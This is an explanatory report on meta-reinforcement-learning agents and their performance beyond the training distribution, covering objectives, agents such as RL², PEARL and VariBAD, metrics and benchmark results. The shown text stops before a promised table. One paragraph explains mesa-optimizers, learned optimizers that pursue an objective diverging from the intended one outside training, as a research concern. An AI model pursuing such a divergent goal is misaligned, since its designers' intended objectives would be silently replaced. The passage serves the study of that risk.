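# How meta-reinforcement-learning agents perform on tasks outside their training distribution

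## What is a meta-reinforcement-learning agent, and when does a task fall outside its training?

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few episodes of experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs much more experience. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the best systems of the day needed tens of thousands of episodes for each Atari video game, or close to 40 days of unbroken play, while a human player needed about two hours. Meta-reinforcement learning does most of the training in a long first phase on other tasks (meta-training), before the agent faces new tasks in a second phase (meta-testing). However, *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) warns that fitting a learning procedure to one collection of tasks may make it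 worse at learning anything else.

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), chooses an action (torques for the motors) and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. After a fixed number of steps, the episode ends and the agent goes back to a starting state. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. Each task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward rule and the physics (the probabilities of moving from one state to the next).

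*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives a standard example, in which a simulated cheetah that can move only in a vertical plane has to run at a target speed between 0 and 2. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the reward at every step is minus the absolute difference between the cheetah's speed and the target. The agent does not observe the target, so it has to work it out from the rewards. If it runs at speed 1.0 and receives −0.5, the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If it then speeds up to 1.2, it will receive −0.3 if the target is 1.5 and −0.7 if the target is 0.5. An agent that has trained on enough target speeds can identify the target this way in a handful of steps, whereas an untrained agent first has to learn to run.

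### The objective

The collection of tasks, with the probability of each, is the task distribution. In the cheetah's case it is the uniform distribution over target speeds from 0 to 2. A trial is a run of consecutive episodes on the same task, across which the agent may keep what it has learned. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Beck and colleagues use, meta-training looks for the weights θ that maximise

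$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h) \;\middle|\; f_\theta, M \right] \right], \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here p(M) is the task distribution and M is one task from it. A trial has H episodes, τ_h is the record of episode h, and G is that episode's return, in which r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The learning procedure f_θ takes the agent's experience so far in the trial and outputs a policy. The inner expectation averages over randomness within a trial, and the outer one averages over tasks. The returns from the first K episodes of a trial do not count.

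The value of K affects how the agent should explore. With K = 0, reward counts from the first step, so the agent has to explore without losing much reward. With K = 1, the cheetah can use a whole episode to try out speeds, however badly it scores, as long as the later episodes benefit.

A meta-reinforcement-learning agent learns in two loops. The outer loop slowly changes the parameters θ over many trials. The inner loop, f_θ, adapts the agent's behaviour within a single trial. "Adaptation" refers only to the inner loop, and in the agents most relevant to this report it happens with the weights fixed.

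Beck and colleagues also describe the problem as one of hidden information. The agent observes the state and the reward, but never observes which task it is in during the trial. According to the theory of such problems, either the full history of the agent's observations or a probability distribution over the possible tasks given that history is enough to make good decisions. Memory-based agents use the history, and inference-based agents use the distribution.

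### RL², a memory-based agent

Duan and colleagues' RL² puts the whole inner loop inside a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next.

1. A trial starts with a fresh hidden state and one task from the distribution.
2. At each step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the previous reward, and a flag that equals 1 if the episode has just ended.
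3. From these inputs and the old hidden state the network computes a new hidden state, and from that a probability for each action.
4. When an episode ends, the robot returns to its starting position but the hidden state carries over. Only the end of the trial clears it.
5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the total discounted reward of whole trials.

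At meta-testing, the weights no longer change, and the hidden state holds whatever the agent has learned about the target speed. The name RL² refers to this nesting of one learning process inside another. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the line of work that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, calls the weight updates slow learning and treats the changes in the hidden state as an implicit form of fast adaptation.

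Such an agent learns to explore during training, without a hand-written rule, because a few probing steps early in a trial sacrifice little reward and help it earn more later.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) published much the same idea in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They also found that performance fell to chance when they withheld the previous reward from the network. Both groups tested their agents on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With five arms and ten pulls, RL² collected 6.7 rewards on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed strategy with strong optimality guarantees, and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy,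 and it reached the Gittins level. So the network could carry out a good enough learning procedure, but the outer training algorithm had failed to find it.

Later memory-based agents replace the recurrent network. A transformer can access the full record of a trial, but the computation required grows with the square of the record's length. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model as the memory, trains it by gradient steps while the episode runs, and combines the result with summaries of earlier episodes. The inputs are still the four that RL² receives.

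### PEARL and VariBAD, two inference-based agents

Unlike RL², an inference-based agent separates estimating which task it faces from acting on that estimate. It stores the estimate in a context, which is a short vector or a probability distribution over such vectors.

PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced, has an encoder network that reads the agent's experience one transition at a time. A transition c_n consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each one the encoder outputs a mean μ_n and a variance σ_n², and the estimate of the context variable z after N transitions is the product of the resulting bell curves:

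$$q(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)$$

The order of the transitions doesn't affect the estimate, which suits the problem because a set of transitions identifies a task equally well in any order. The inverse variances add up in this kind of product, so every further transition narrows the estimate, whether or not meta-training included similar transitions.

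Before the first episode PEARL has no experience of the task, so it samples z from a standard bell curve centred on zero. It holds that value for the whole episode and acts as if it were right. The cheetah, in effect, guesses a target speed and runs at it for 200 steps. Afterwards the encoder takes in the new transitions, the estimate narrows, and the agent samples again. This is posterior sampling, an old idea in reinforcement learning, except that PEARL learns the estimation procedure from data. A penalty during meta-training keeps the estimate of z close to the standard bell curve unless a departure helps predict returns, so z should carry only what the policy needs. Because the policy can learn from stored data, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training than earlier methods.

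An agent wastes time if it guesses the task and commits to that guess for a whole episode. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) updates its estimate of the task at every step. It gives the policy the mean and spread of the whole distribution over possible tasks, whereas PEARL gives only one sample. The policy can then account for its uncertainty and act to reduce it when that is worthwhile.

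VariBAD's encoder is a recurrent network, much like the one in RL². What trains it is a second network, the decoder, which has to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial from the context, including those still to come. For each step t, meta-training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})} \left[ \log p(\tau \mid m) \right] - \mathrm{KL}\left( q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1}) \right)$$

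where m is the context, τ_{:t} the experience up to step t, and τ the whole trial. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second is a measure of the distance between the new estimate and the previous one, and it discourages changes that the latest evidence does not support. A separate reinforcement-learning loss trains the policy. At meta-testing the decoder is gone, and the agent runs on the encoder and the policy with fixed weights.

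Zintgraf and colleagues compared these ways of exploring on a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. Their benchmark was the Bayes-optimal agent, which gets the highest possible average return given only the task distribution. That agent searches the cells systematically and goes straight to the goal from the second episode on. VariBAD matched its performance from the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. On the simulated robots, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and PEARL began to perform well in the third. Some of PEARL's lag is by design, because it holds one guess about the task for a whole episode. Comparing first-episode scores therefore understates PEARL's ability to adapt.

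The two groups are less distinct than their labels suggest. Zintgraf and colleagues themselves observe that VariBAD without its decoder and prediction loss is essentially RL².

Finn and colleagues' model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead trains a policy's starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps on data from a new task produce good behaviour. Because the policy adapts through an ordinary learning rule, it can in principle keep improving on tasks outside the training distribution under certain conditions, which Beck and colleagues do not specify.

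### Four tests for one running robot

A cheetah agent might be meta-trained on target speeds from 0 to 2, with one body and one floor. Researchers can then test it on new tasks in at least four ways, and its results in one kind of test do little to predict its results in another.

**New speeds from the same range.** The agent gets a target speed, such as 1.37, that was not used in training but could have been. The founding papers mostly measured this kind of generalization, called interpolation. Rakelly and colleagues trained on 100 target speeds and tested on 30 held-out speeds from the same distribution. A good score shows that the agent has learned something more general than a list of 100 speeds, but not how it would perform outside the training range, at speed 3 for example.

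**Goals beyond the range.** Now the target speed is 3. The body, the floor and the form of the reward are the same, but the target is outside its training range, so the agent has to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues tried a mild version of this early on. They trained an agent on two-armed bandits in which one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, then tested it on pairs with other probabilities, including 90% and 10%. They reported that the learned procedure generalised to related distributions "to a certain extent". A running robot is a harder case than a bandit because, to succeed at speed 3, the agent has to identify a target it never had to identify in training and also run faster than it ever had to.

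**Changed physics.** The target is 1.37 again, but the torso is twice as heavy or the floor is slippery. The rewards still indicate the right speed, though the motor commands that used to produce it no longer do. Whether the task is outside the training distribution depends on the physics the agent trained on. A new body is outside it if the cheetah trained on a single body, or on a range of bodies that excludes the new one. Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents on 40 versions of a two-legged walker with randomised physical parameters and tested them on ten more. Those tests were interpolation because all 50 versions came from one distribution.

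A task can fall outside an agent's training because it belongs to a new task family. A task family is a set of tasks that differ only in numbers such as a speed or a goal position. Jumping over a hurdle is a new family for a simulated cheetah that has trained only on running speeds, because no target speed turns running into jumping. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built their benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks around this difference between varying a number within a family and changing the family. They argued that an agent trained only on running speeds cannot generalise to entirely new tasks. Similarly, an agent is unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if its training was narrow and contained no doors. They therefore proposed training on a broader range of tasks. In the benchmark's hardest setting, the agent trains on 45 families and then meets others. The positions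 of objects and goals vary, so the families partly overlap. For example, closing a drawer and pushing a block look nearly the same from some starting points.

Researchers differ on whether such a test counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), the usual term for tasks that training could not have produced. Yu and colleagues define the problem as if the training and test families came from one broad distribution of manipulation tasks, which would make a new family another draw from it. Najar and colleagues treat the same held-out families as OOD because the agent encounters them only at meta-testing. The second reading fits what the agent experiences, because the training process could generate only 45 families, however broad a distribution its designers had in mind. By the same reasoning, a target speed of 1.37 is in distribution, since the process that generated the 100 training speeds could have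 generated it too.

### What the objective leaves open

These distinctions matter because J is an average over tasks, weighted by p(M), so a task with probability zero contributes nothing to it. Suppose two agents behave identically for every target between 0 and 2, but at a target of 3 one runs smoothly and the other falls over. Both have the same J, so meta-training does not favor the first, and no gradient pushes the second towards running smoothly at 3.

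The agent's inputs also fall outside the training data. During meta-training, a cheetah moving at speed 1 always received a reward between −1 and 0, because no target was more than 1 away. With a target speed of 3, it receives −2. Neither the recurrent network in RL² nor the encoders of PEARL and VariBAD received a speed of 1 with a reward of −2 during training. Each will still produce an output, but that output depends on how the trained network happens to extrapolate, which the training objective did not specify.

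Even a Bayes-optimal agent can fail on tasks outside its training distribution. It uses that distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of the evidence. A task with prior probability zero therefore keeps probability zero after any amount of evidence. Getting closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour, as RL² and VariBAD aim to do, improves an agent's performance on the tasks it trained for but does not guarantee any improvement on others.

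An agent may still succeed on a task outside its training distribution. Neural networks often behave sensibly a little way past their data, and a gait that works at speed 2 may well work at 2.1. Even interpolation requires some generalisation, since the agent meta-trains on only a sample of tasks, and Beck and colleagues describe tests outside the distribution as a worse version of the same problem. In 2019, Zintgraf and colleagues expected that on such tasks their own method's inference would go wrong and its policy would be unable to interpret the altered estimate. Only experiments can show how far performance drops in practice, and on which kinds of task.

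These agents also interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when a training process (the base optimizer) produces a model that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Such a model could pursue an objective that matches the intended one on the training distribution but differs from it elsewhere. They named the work of Duan and Wang as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. RL² deliberately uses one learning algorithm to find another, so researchers can use it to study what might otherwise arise by accident. However, Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-optimizer" for systems that internally search through options for those that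 score well on an explicit objective, and adapting well to new tasks is not enough to show that an RL² agent does this.

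## How is the loss of performance measured?

Experiments on unfamiliar tasks usually report a success rate or a return. The success rate is the percentage of episodes in which the agent meets a fixed criterion, such as moving an object to within a set distance of its target. It has the same scale for every task, but a near miss counts the same as not moving at all. The return reflects partial progress, but its size depends on how the designers wrote the reward rule. In the Meta-World benchmark, for example, success at picking up and placing an object earned a reward of about 1,200 per step under the first reward rule and 10 under the second, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+*.

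Two measures compare scores inside and outside the training distribution. If S_in is the average score on held-out tasks from the training distribution, and S_out the average score on OOD tasks, then

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{S_{\text{out}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

The adaptation gain is the score in the last episode of a trial minus the score in the first. It can differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

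Some researchers measure S_in on the training tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, defines its generalisation gap as training performance minus test performance. On OOD tasks, this gap combines the loss from leaving the training distribution with any loss on new tasks within it. Measuring S_in on held-out tasks from the training distribution separates the two losses.

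### Two invented agents

Suppose agents A and B face trials of three episodes, and a policy without memory attempts the same OOD tasks. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Inside, episode 1 | Inside, episode 2 | Inside, episode 3 | Outside, episode 1 | Outside, episode 2 | Outside, episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 80% | 90% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| Agent B | 30% | 42% | 50% | 25% | 31% | 35% |
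| Policy without memory | – | – | – | 34% | 34% | 34% |

In the last episode, A's score falls 54 points outside the training distribution, from 90% to 36%, so it retains 40% of its score. B's falls 15 points, from 50% to 35%, so it retains 70%. A still scores slightly higher than B outside the distribution, and B looks more robust on both measures only because it had a lower score to begin with. The policy without memory scores 34% on these tasks, so neither agent gains much from its memory.

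Outside the training distribution, the adaptation gain is 2 points for A and 10 for B. B improves during the trial, but it starts so low that it finishes only one point above a memoryless policy, which cannot adapt. An agent can score low at first because it is exploring. On a grid with hidden goals, the agents in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) spent most of the first episode searching places where the goal had been in training, so on unseen tasks they scored much lower in that episode than in the last. On simulated robots, where every reward gives information about the task, the paper's own agent scored nearly the same in its first and last episodes. An adaptation gain near zero can therefore mean either that the agent adapted within a few steps or that it never adapted, and only a comparison with a memoryless policy can show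 which.

Real results can look like the invented ones. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (2026) compared five inference-based agents, all trained from stored data, on a task in which a point must find a goal and is rewarded only near it. The new method, MetaSTAR, had a final-episode return of 36 inside the training distribution and 7 outside, a retained share of 19%. An older method, CSRO, scored 2 inside and 8 outside, a retained share of 400%. CSRO's share is so high because it had barely learned the training tasks. Outside the distribution, all five agents scored between 6 and 10, and with three training runs each, the differences are within the noise.

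The gap has the same weakness. A policy that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero, as the 2021 survey points out. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that several methods that generate their own training levels had small gaps because they did badly on both training and test levels.

There is still an argument for reporting the gap. Benchmark tasks seldom resemble the jobs people will eventually use an agent for, so a user may prefer the agent whose training score better predicts its score on other tasks. B is a reasonable choice only for someone who needs that prediction. The survey recommends looking at test performance first and using the gap to break ties, or when assurance matters more than the expected score.

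### Why ratios fail for negative returns

The running-speed task penalises errors in speed, so the highest possible return is zero. MetaSTAR scored −53 on speeds inside its training range and −107 on speeds outside it. Dividing the second score by the first gives a retained share of 202%, even though the agent's error roughly doubled.

Inverting the fraction gives 50%, which looks plausible but is also arbitrary. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a 200-step episode would change neither what the agent does nor which policy is best, but it would raise the scores to 147 and 93 and the retained share to 63%. The gap between the scores would still be 54, but doubling every reward would double the gap and leave the ratio unchanged.

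A normalised score avoids both problems by placing a result between two reference points:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S - S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}$$

Researchers usually normalise Atari scores using a random agent as the low point and an average human as the high point. A policy without memory and an agent told the true task are more informative low and high points for OOD tasks. In the invented example, if an agent told the task scored 84% outside the training distribution, A's normalised score would be (36 − 34)/(84 − 34), or 4%, and B's would be 2%.

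Normalising rewards does not make different tasks equivalent. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that rescaled rewards can still have different distributions when the reward rules encode different objectives, and argues that, for this reason, no single number can quantify generalisation in reinforcement learning. Success rates are less affected, because a rate of zero always means that the agent never succeeded. The share of its training success rate that an agent retains on tasks outside the training distribution is informative when the agent has clearly learned its training tasks and a policy without memory scores close to zero.

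### What a score should be compared with

The gap between **a policy without memory** and a better-informed one shows whether memory could help. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call an environment memory improvable if agents do better when they receive more information about its state, with other factors roughly equal. In their version of the game Battleship, an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit sets the lower bound. An agent given a grid of all its past hits and misses sets an upper bound that a good memory could reach. An agent that can also see the ships sets another upper bound, which is often out of reach.

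Other factors are hard to hold equal when comparing agents. Tao and colleagues found that, on simulated robots, recurrent agents given only part of the state more often than not beat memoryless agents given all of it. The recurrent network must have helped in some way besides recovering the hidden information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) calls this kind of effect memory bias. Researchers can estimate it by giving the full state to both kinds of agent and comparing their scores, since neither then needs to remember anything.

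How the researchers remove the memory also matters. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained a transformer that keeps a short summary of earlier experience, and tested it on new tasks from its training distribution. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door. Its chance of opening the door rose from about 15% on the first attempt to over 80% on the ninth. An agent trained without the summary opened 2 doors in 500 steps, while the agent with the summary opened 29. In a maze task, the summary made little difference at that length. Agents reached 80% of the goals with it and 74% without it, so a good score on that task is weak evidence of memory.

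On a card-counting task and in long runs through the maze, an agent that had trained with a summary and then had it cleared did much worse than one that had never had a summary, because it had not learned to manage without one. Clearing an agent's memory therefore measures how much the agent relies on it, rather than how much memory improves performance, which can be measured by training a separate agent without memory. When Wang, Xue and colleagues instead replaced the summary with one from another room, the agent tended to go to that room's key position first, so the contents of the memory were guiding its actions.

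OOD tasks may be harder or easier than the training tasks, and the scores of an agent that is told the true task help to show which. In the running-speed experiment, FOCAL, an older method, scored −164 inside its training range and −115 outside it. Without the informed agent's scores, it is unclear whether FOCAL generalised well or its targets were easier.

What the informed agent's score measures depends on the tasks it trained on. If it trained on the OOD tasks, its score shows roughly what is achievable there. If it trained only on speeds from 0 to 2 and is then given a speed of 3, its score shows whether the policy can run at that speed without having to infer it. An agent that fails even then has a problem with acting, however well it infers the task.

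Researchers often call an informed agent an oracle and treat its score as an upper bound, but trained agents sometimes exceed it. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), a recurrent agent beat the oracle on a cheetah with varying density and friction. Zintgraf and colleagues found that PEARL slightly outperformed their oracle, which they attributed to PEARL's different training algorithm. Researchers also use "oracle" for agents that don't know the answer. On the hidden-goal grid, the agents labelled as oracles still had to search for the goal, and they searched the test locations before the outermost training locations. Their scores are a benchmark for good exploration of the test tasks, which is easier to match than the score of an agent that knows where the goal is.

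One baseline is an agent trained from scratch on the test task. If it gets only the same few episodes as the meta-trained agent, the comparison shows whether meta-training helped at all on the new task. A full training run instead shows what an ordinary learner eventually achieves, which meta-learning papers often call asymptotic performance. Beck and colleagues note that an ordinary algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of steps just to learn to walk to one point on a circle.

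One baseline is the same agent's score on in-distribution tasks. An agent that scores 36% on out-of-distribution tasks may have dropped from 90% on in-distribution tasks, or it may perform poorly on both. The comparison is fair only if both sets of tasks allow the same number of episodes and use the same success criterion.

### Reporting choices that change the conclusion

Training the same agent twice with different random seeds gives different results, and papers commonly average three to five runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score across games varied so much from set to set that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20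 or 30 that researchers had assumed were plenty.

They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. They also recommend computing confidence intervals by resampling the runs within each task, though these intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task.

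The interquartile mean can hide failures in OOD tests, because they may be among the runs it discards. If eight runs score 0, 0, 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 and 90, the interquartile mean is 80 and the ordinary mean is 62.5. A plot of the share of runs above each score, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, shows the two failures. Some work on robustness also reports the average over the worst 10% of test tasks.

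*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports scores inside and outside the training distribution separately, as interquartile means over 16 environment seeds. Because of the cost, each method had only one meta-training run. The reported intervals therefore reflect variation between environment seeds but not between meta-training runs, and a second run might extrapolate quite differently.

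Test episodes also add noise. If A and B had each attempted 100 independent OOD episodes, the standard error of each success rate would be about 5 points, so the difference between 36% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

**Best score or final score.** An agent's performance goes up and down during training, so the best of several evaluations is higher on average than the last one. The published scores for CURL, an Atari method, were the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older rival, the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's published results. For another method, the developers had picked the best of eight settings separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this selection on DER with a setting that had no effect, and the selection alone accounted for much of the reported improvement.

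How agents rank can depend on how many episodes they get to adapt and how long a trial lasts. PEARL does badly in comparisons that stop after one episode, as the previous section explained. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained their agents on trials of at most 500 steps and then let them continue for 4,000 steps in the same room. The table gives the number of doors opened in 500 steps.

| Type of memory | Trial of the training length | Last 500 of 4,000 steps |
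|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| Recurrent network | 29.6 | 40.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Growing set of summaries | 29.6 | 10.6 |

Four agents performed almost equally at the trial length used in training but very differently at a length they had not seen, even though the room came from the training distribution. An experiment that gives agents extra episodes on an OOD task may therefore be testing the effects of both the unfamiliar task and the longer trial.

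**Test tasks can influence the choice of settings.** Designers choose learning rates, network sizes and stopping points by trying several and keeping the best. If they judge by the score at speed 3, that speed has helped shape the agent, even though the agent never trained on it. The usual remedy is to choose settings using separate validation tasks and keep the test tasks back until the end. Not every comparison does this. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* chose the single best recurrent design for each benchmark by its results on that benchmark, and took some of the rival scores directly from earlier publications. Part of any advantage the recurrent agents show may come from this selection.

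## How much is lost when the goal lies beyond the training range?

The simplest way to take an agent outside its training distribution is to change only the goal, keeping the same body, physics and form of reward. Researchers have mostly done this with two simulated robots, the half-cheetah, which must run at a target speed, and the four-legged ant, which must run in a target direction. When researchers scored goals individually in an early test, every agent did worse the further the goal lay from its training. Later results range from no loss to scores below zero, and the same algorithm can keep half its score in one experiment and none in another.

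### Running faster than in training

In *Meta-Q-Learning*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) designed the speed test that later work adopted. They had noticed that the standard benchmarks barely separated meta-learning agents from simpler ones. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, did about as well as PEARL and MAML on held-out tasks when its only means of adapting was a recurrent network that summarised its recent experience. They concluded that the training and test tasks were "quite similar to each other" and called for better benchmarks.

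Their own test has two versions, both with target speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 metres per second at meta-testing. In the Medium version, agents train on targets from 0 to 2.5, directly below the test range. In the Hard version, training targets stop at 1.5, which is one metre per second below the slowest test speed.

Fakoor and colleagues' agent, MQL, processes its experience with a recurrent network and also fine-tunes its policy, using 200 steps from the new task and a reweighted selection of old experience. On Medium it scored far higher than PEARL, whose weights stay fixed at meta-testing. The reweighting also produces an estimate of how closely the stored experience resembles the new task. The estimate was about 0.4 on held-out speeds from the training range, 0.2 on Medium and close to 0 on Hard.

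On Hard, Fakoor and colleagues compared MQL with the recurrent version of TD3. MQL was well ahead after both 200 steps and 1,200 steps (six episodes), though the results varied a lot between training runs. The 1,200-step comparison slightly disadvantages the recurrent agent, because Fakoor and colleagues reset its hidden state at the start of each episode, so it could not use the five extra episodes. An agent like RL², which keeps its hidden state for a whole trial, could have used them.

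In another test, both agents collected 800 steps in one unbroken episode. They did much worse, and MQL's lead almost disappeared. The usual episode lasts 200 steps, so this test changed the episode length as well as the target speed, and either could explain the drop.

### What would an agent score if it simply stopped at its top speed?

Fakoor and colleagues published these returns as curves, which are enough to rank the agents. To judge how bad a low score is, we need a reference point, and the reward rule provides one. Each step costs the cheetah its error in speed, so for speed v and target v\*, over 200 steps

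$$\text{return} = -200 \times \text{average of } |v - v^*|$$

A hypothetical "capped" agent matches any target speed in its training range and runs at the top of that range when the target is faster. The test targets average 2.75 metres per second. On Hard, the capped agent is too slow by an average of 1.25 metres per second and loses 250 reward per episode. On Medium, it is too slow by 0.25 metres per second and loses 50. The table adds some other simple behaviours.

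| What the cheetah does | Average return, Medium | Average return, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every target | 0 | 0 |
| Runs at the fastest trained speed | −50 | −250 |
| Runs at the middle of its training range | −300 | −400 |
| Stands still | −550 | −550 |

Real scores will be somewhat lower, because the cheetah starts from rest and many versions of the environment subtract a small penalty for motor effort. MetaSTAR's score of −53 on familiar speeds, in the experiment described in the previous section, gives a rough idea of the size of these reductions, although it also includes errors in inferring the target. An agent that runs well but cannot exceed its training range should therefore score roughly −100 on Medium or −300 on Hard. A much lower score means the agent has another problem, such as a bad estimate of the target or a gait that breaks down.

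The capped agent also shows that Medium and Hard scores are not directly comparable. It scores 200 points lower on Hard, although its skill at inferring and running is the same in both versions and only its top speed differs.

### Scores fall with distance

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) uses both speed tests and adds one for direction. Its agent, MIER, infers its context by fitting a model that predicts rewards and next states. It then fine-tunes its policy on old experience that the model has relabelled to fit the new task. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and each method was trained three times. On the speed tests, the agents trained on 100 tasks and were tested on 30 new ones.

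MIER matched MQL on Medium and beat MQL, PEARL and MAML on Hard. Mendonca and colleagues did not have MQL's code and copied its results from the earlier paper, so part of the difference on Hard may come from the set-up. Without the relabelling, MIER did worse on both speed tests. They also compared MIER with RL² on familiar tasks, but their discussion of speed and direction extrapolation covers only PEARL, MAML and MQL, so these experiments give little information about how a plain memory-based agent extrapolates.

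*Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation* (Peng, Zhu and Jiao, 2021) later ran the same tests on another agent, FLAP, again with three training runs. FLAP uses a second network to predict the last layer of its policy from the latest transition, and takes no gradient steps on the new task. It did about as well as MIER or better on speed and direction. The paper describes FLAP's advantage on out-of-distribution tasks as up to double the average return, but such a ratio has no clear meaning on the speed tests, where the best possible return is zero.

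An average over all the test tasks hides how quickly performance falls. Mendonca and colleagues therefore plotted the scores task by task, for the Hard training range and for direction. PEARL, MAML and both versions of MIER all got worse as the tasks got further from those used in training, but both versions of MIER stayed ahead of the other agents.

Some of this decline would occur even if the agent inferred every target correctly. An agent capped at its top training speed of 1.5 metres per second scores −200 at a target of 2.5 and −300 at 3.0, losing another 20 points for each extra 0.1. If an agent's scores fall at that rate, it is probably running at a constant speed as the target speed rises. A faster fall would mean that its running is also getting worse. A slower fall would mean that it is speeding up at least partly with the target.

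### Running in a direction missing from training

In the direction test, the ant trains on directions from three quarters of a circle. It then gets 400 steps of experience with each of ten directions from the remaining quarter. The reward is the ant's speed along the target direction, so running at an angle δ to that direction earns cos δ times the reward for running along it at the same speed.

Written as angles, the test goals lie beyond the training range, which runs from 0 to 1.5π radians, while the tests run from 1.5π to 2π. On the circle, however, 2π is the same direction as 0, so there are trained directions on both sides of the missing quarter. The nearest one is never more than 45° away. An ant that always chose it would keep cos 45°, or 71%, of its forward speed at worst, and on average

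$$\frac{4}{\pi} \int_0^{\pi/4} \cos\delta \, d\delta \approx 0.90$$

An ant that always ran along the same edge of the missing quarter, even when the other edge was nearer, would keep 64%. One that picked a trained direction at random would average −27%, because two thirds of the trained directions point away from the middle of the missing quarter.

An agent that loses much more than 10% of its score therefore has a bigger problem than failing to extrapolate the direction. It may have chosen the wrong trained direction, run more slowly or fallen over. Some versions of the environment penalize effort or reward staying upright, which would change these percentages slightly.

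MIER beat PEARL and MAML by a large margin on this test. All the agents did worst towards the middle of the missing quarter, where the nearest trained direction is furthest from the target. An agent that takes the nearest trained direction loses only 6% when the target is 20° from the edge, but 29% at 45°.

### Agents that learn from stored data

Several recent studies report their direction results in tables, so they can be compared with these percentages. Their agents all learn offline, from stored data. The researchers first train a separate, ordinary agent on each training task and save its experience. The meta-reinforcement-learning agent then learns only from those records and does not act until meta-testing.

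The agent learns to infer the task from another agent's experience but has to infer it from its own at meta-testing, which adds a difficulty unrelated to new goals. The MetaSTAR paper measured the effect on the ant, in a standard test that did not separate familiar from unfamiliar directions. FOCAL scored 194 when it received stored experience from the test task and 115 when it had to collect its own. MetaSTAR's score fell only from 236 to 230.

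Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-DT*, divided the circle as Mendonca and colleagues did. Meta-DT is a transformer that predicts the next action from a context, recent history and the return it should aim for. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained an inference-based agent whose context has to help predict several steps ahead. The table shows their ant results beside those from the MetaSTAR experiment. FOCAL, CSRO and CORRO are older offline agents that infer a context.

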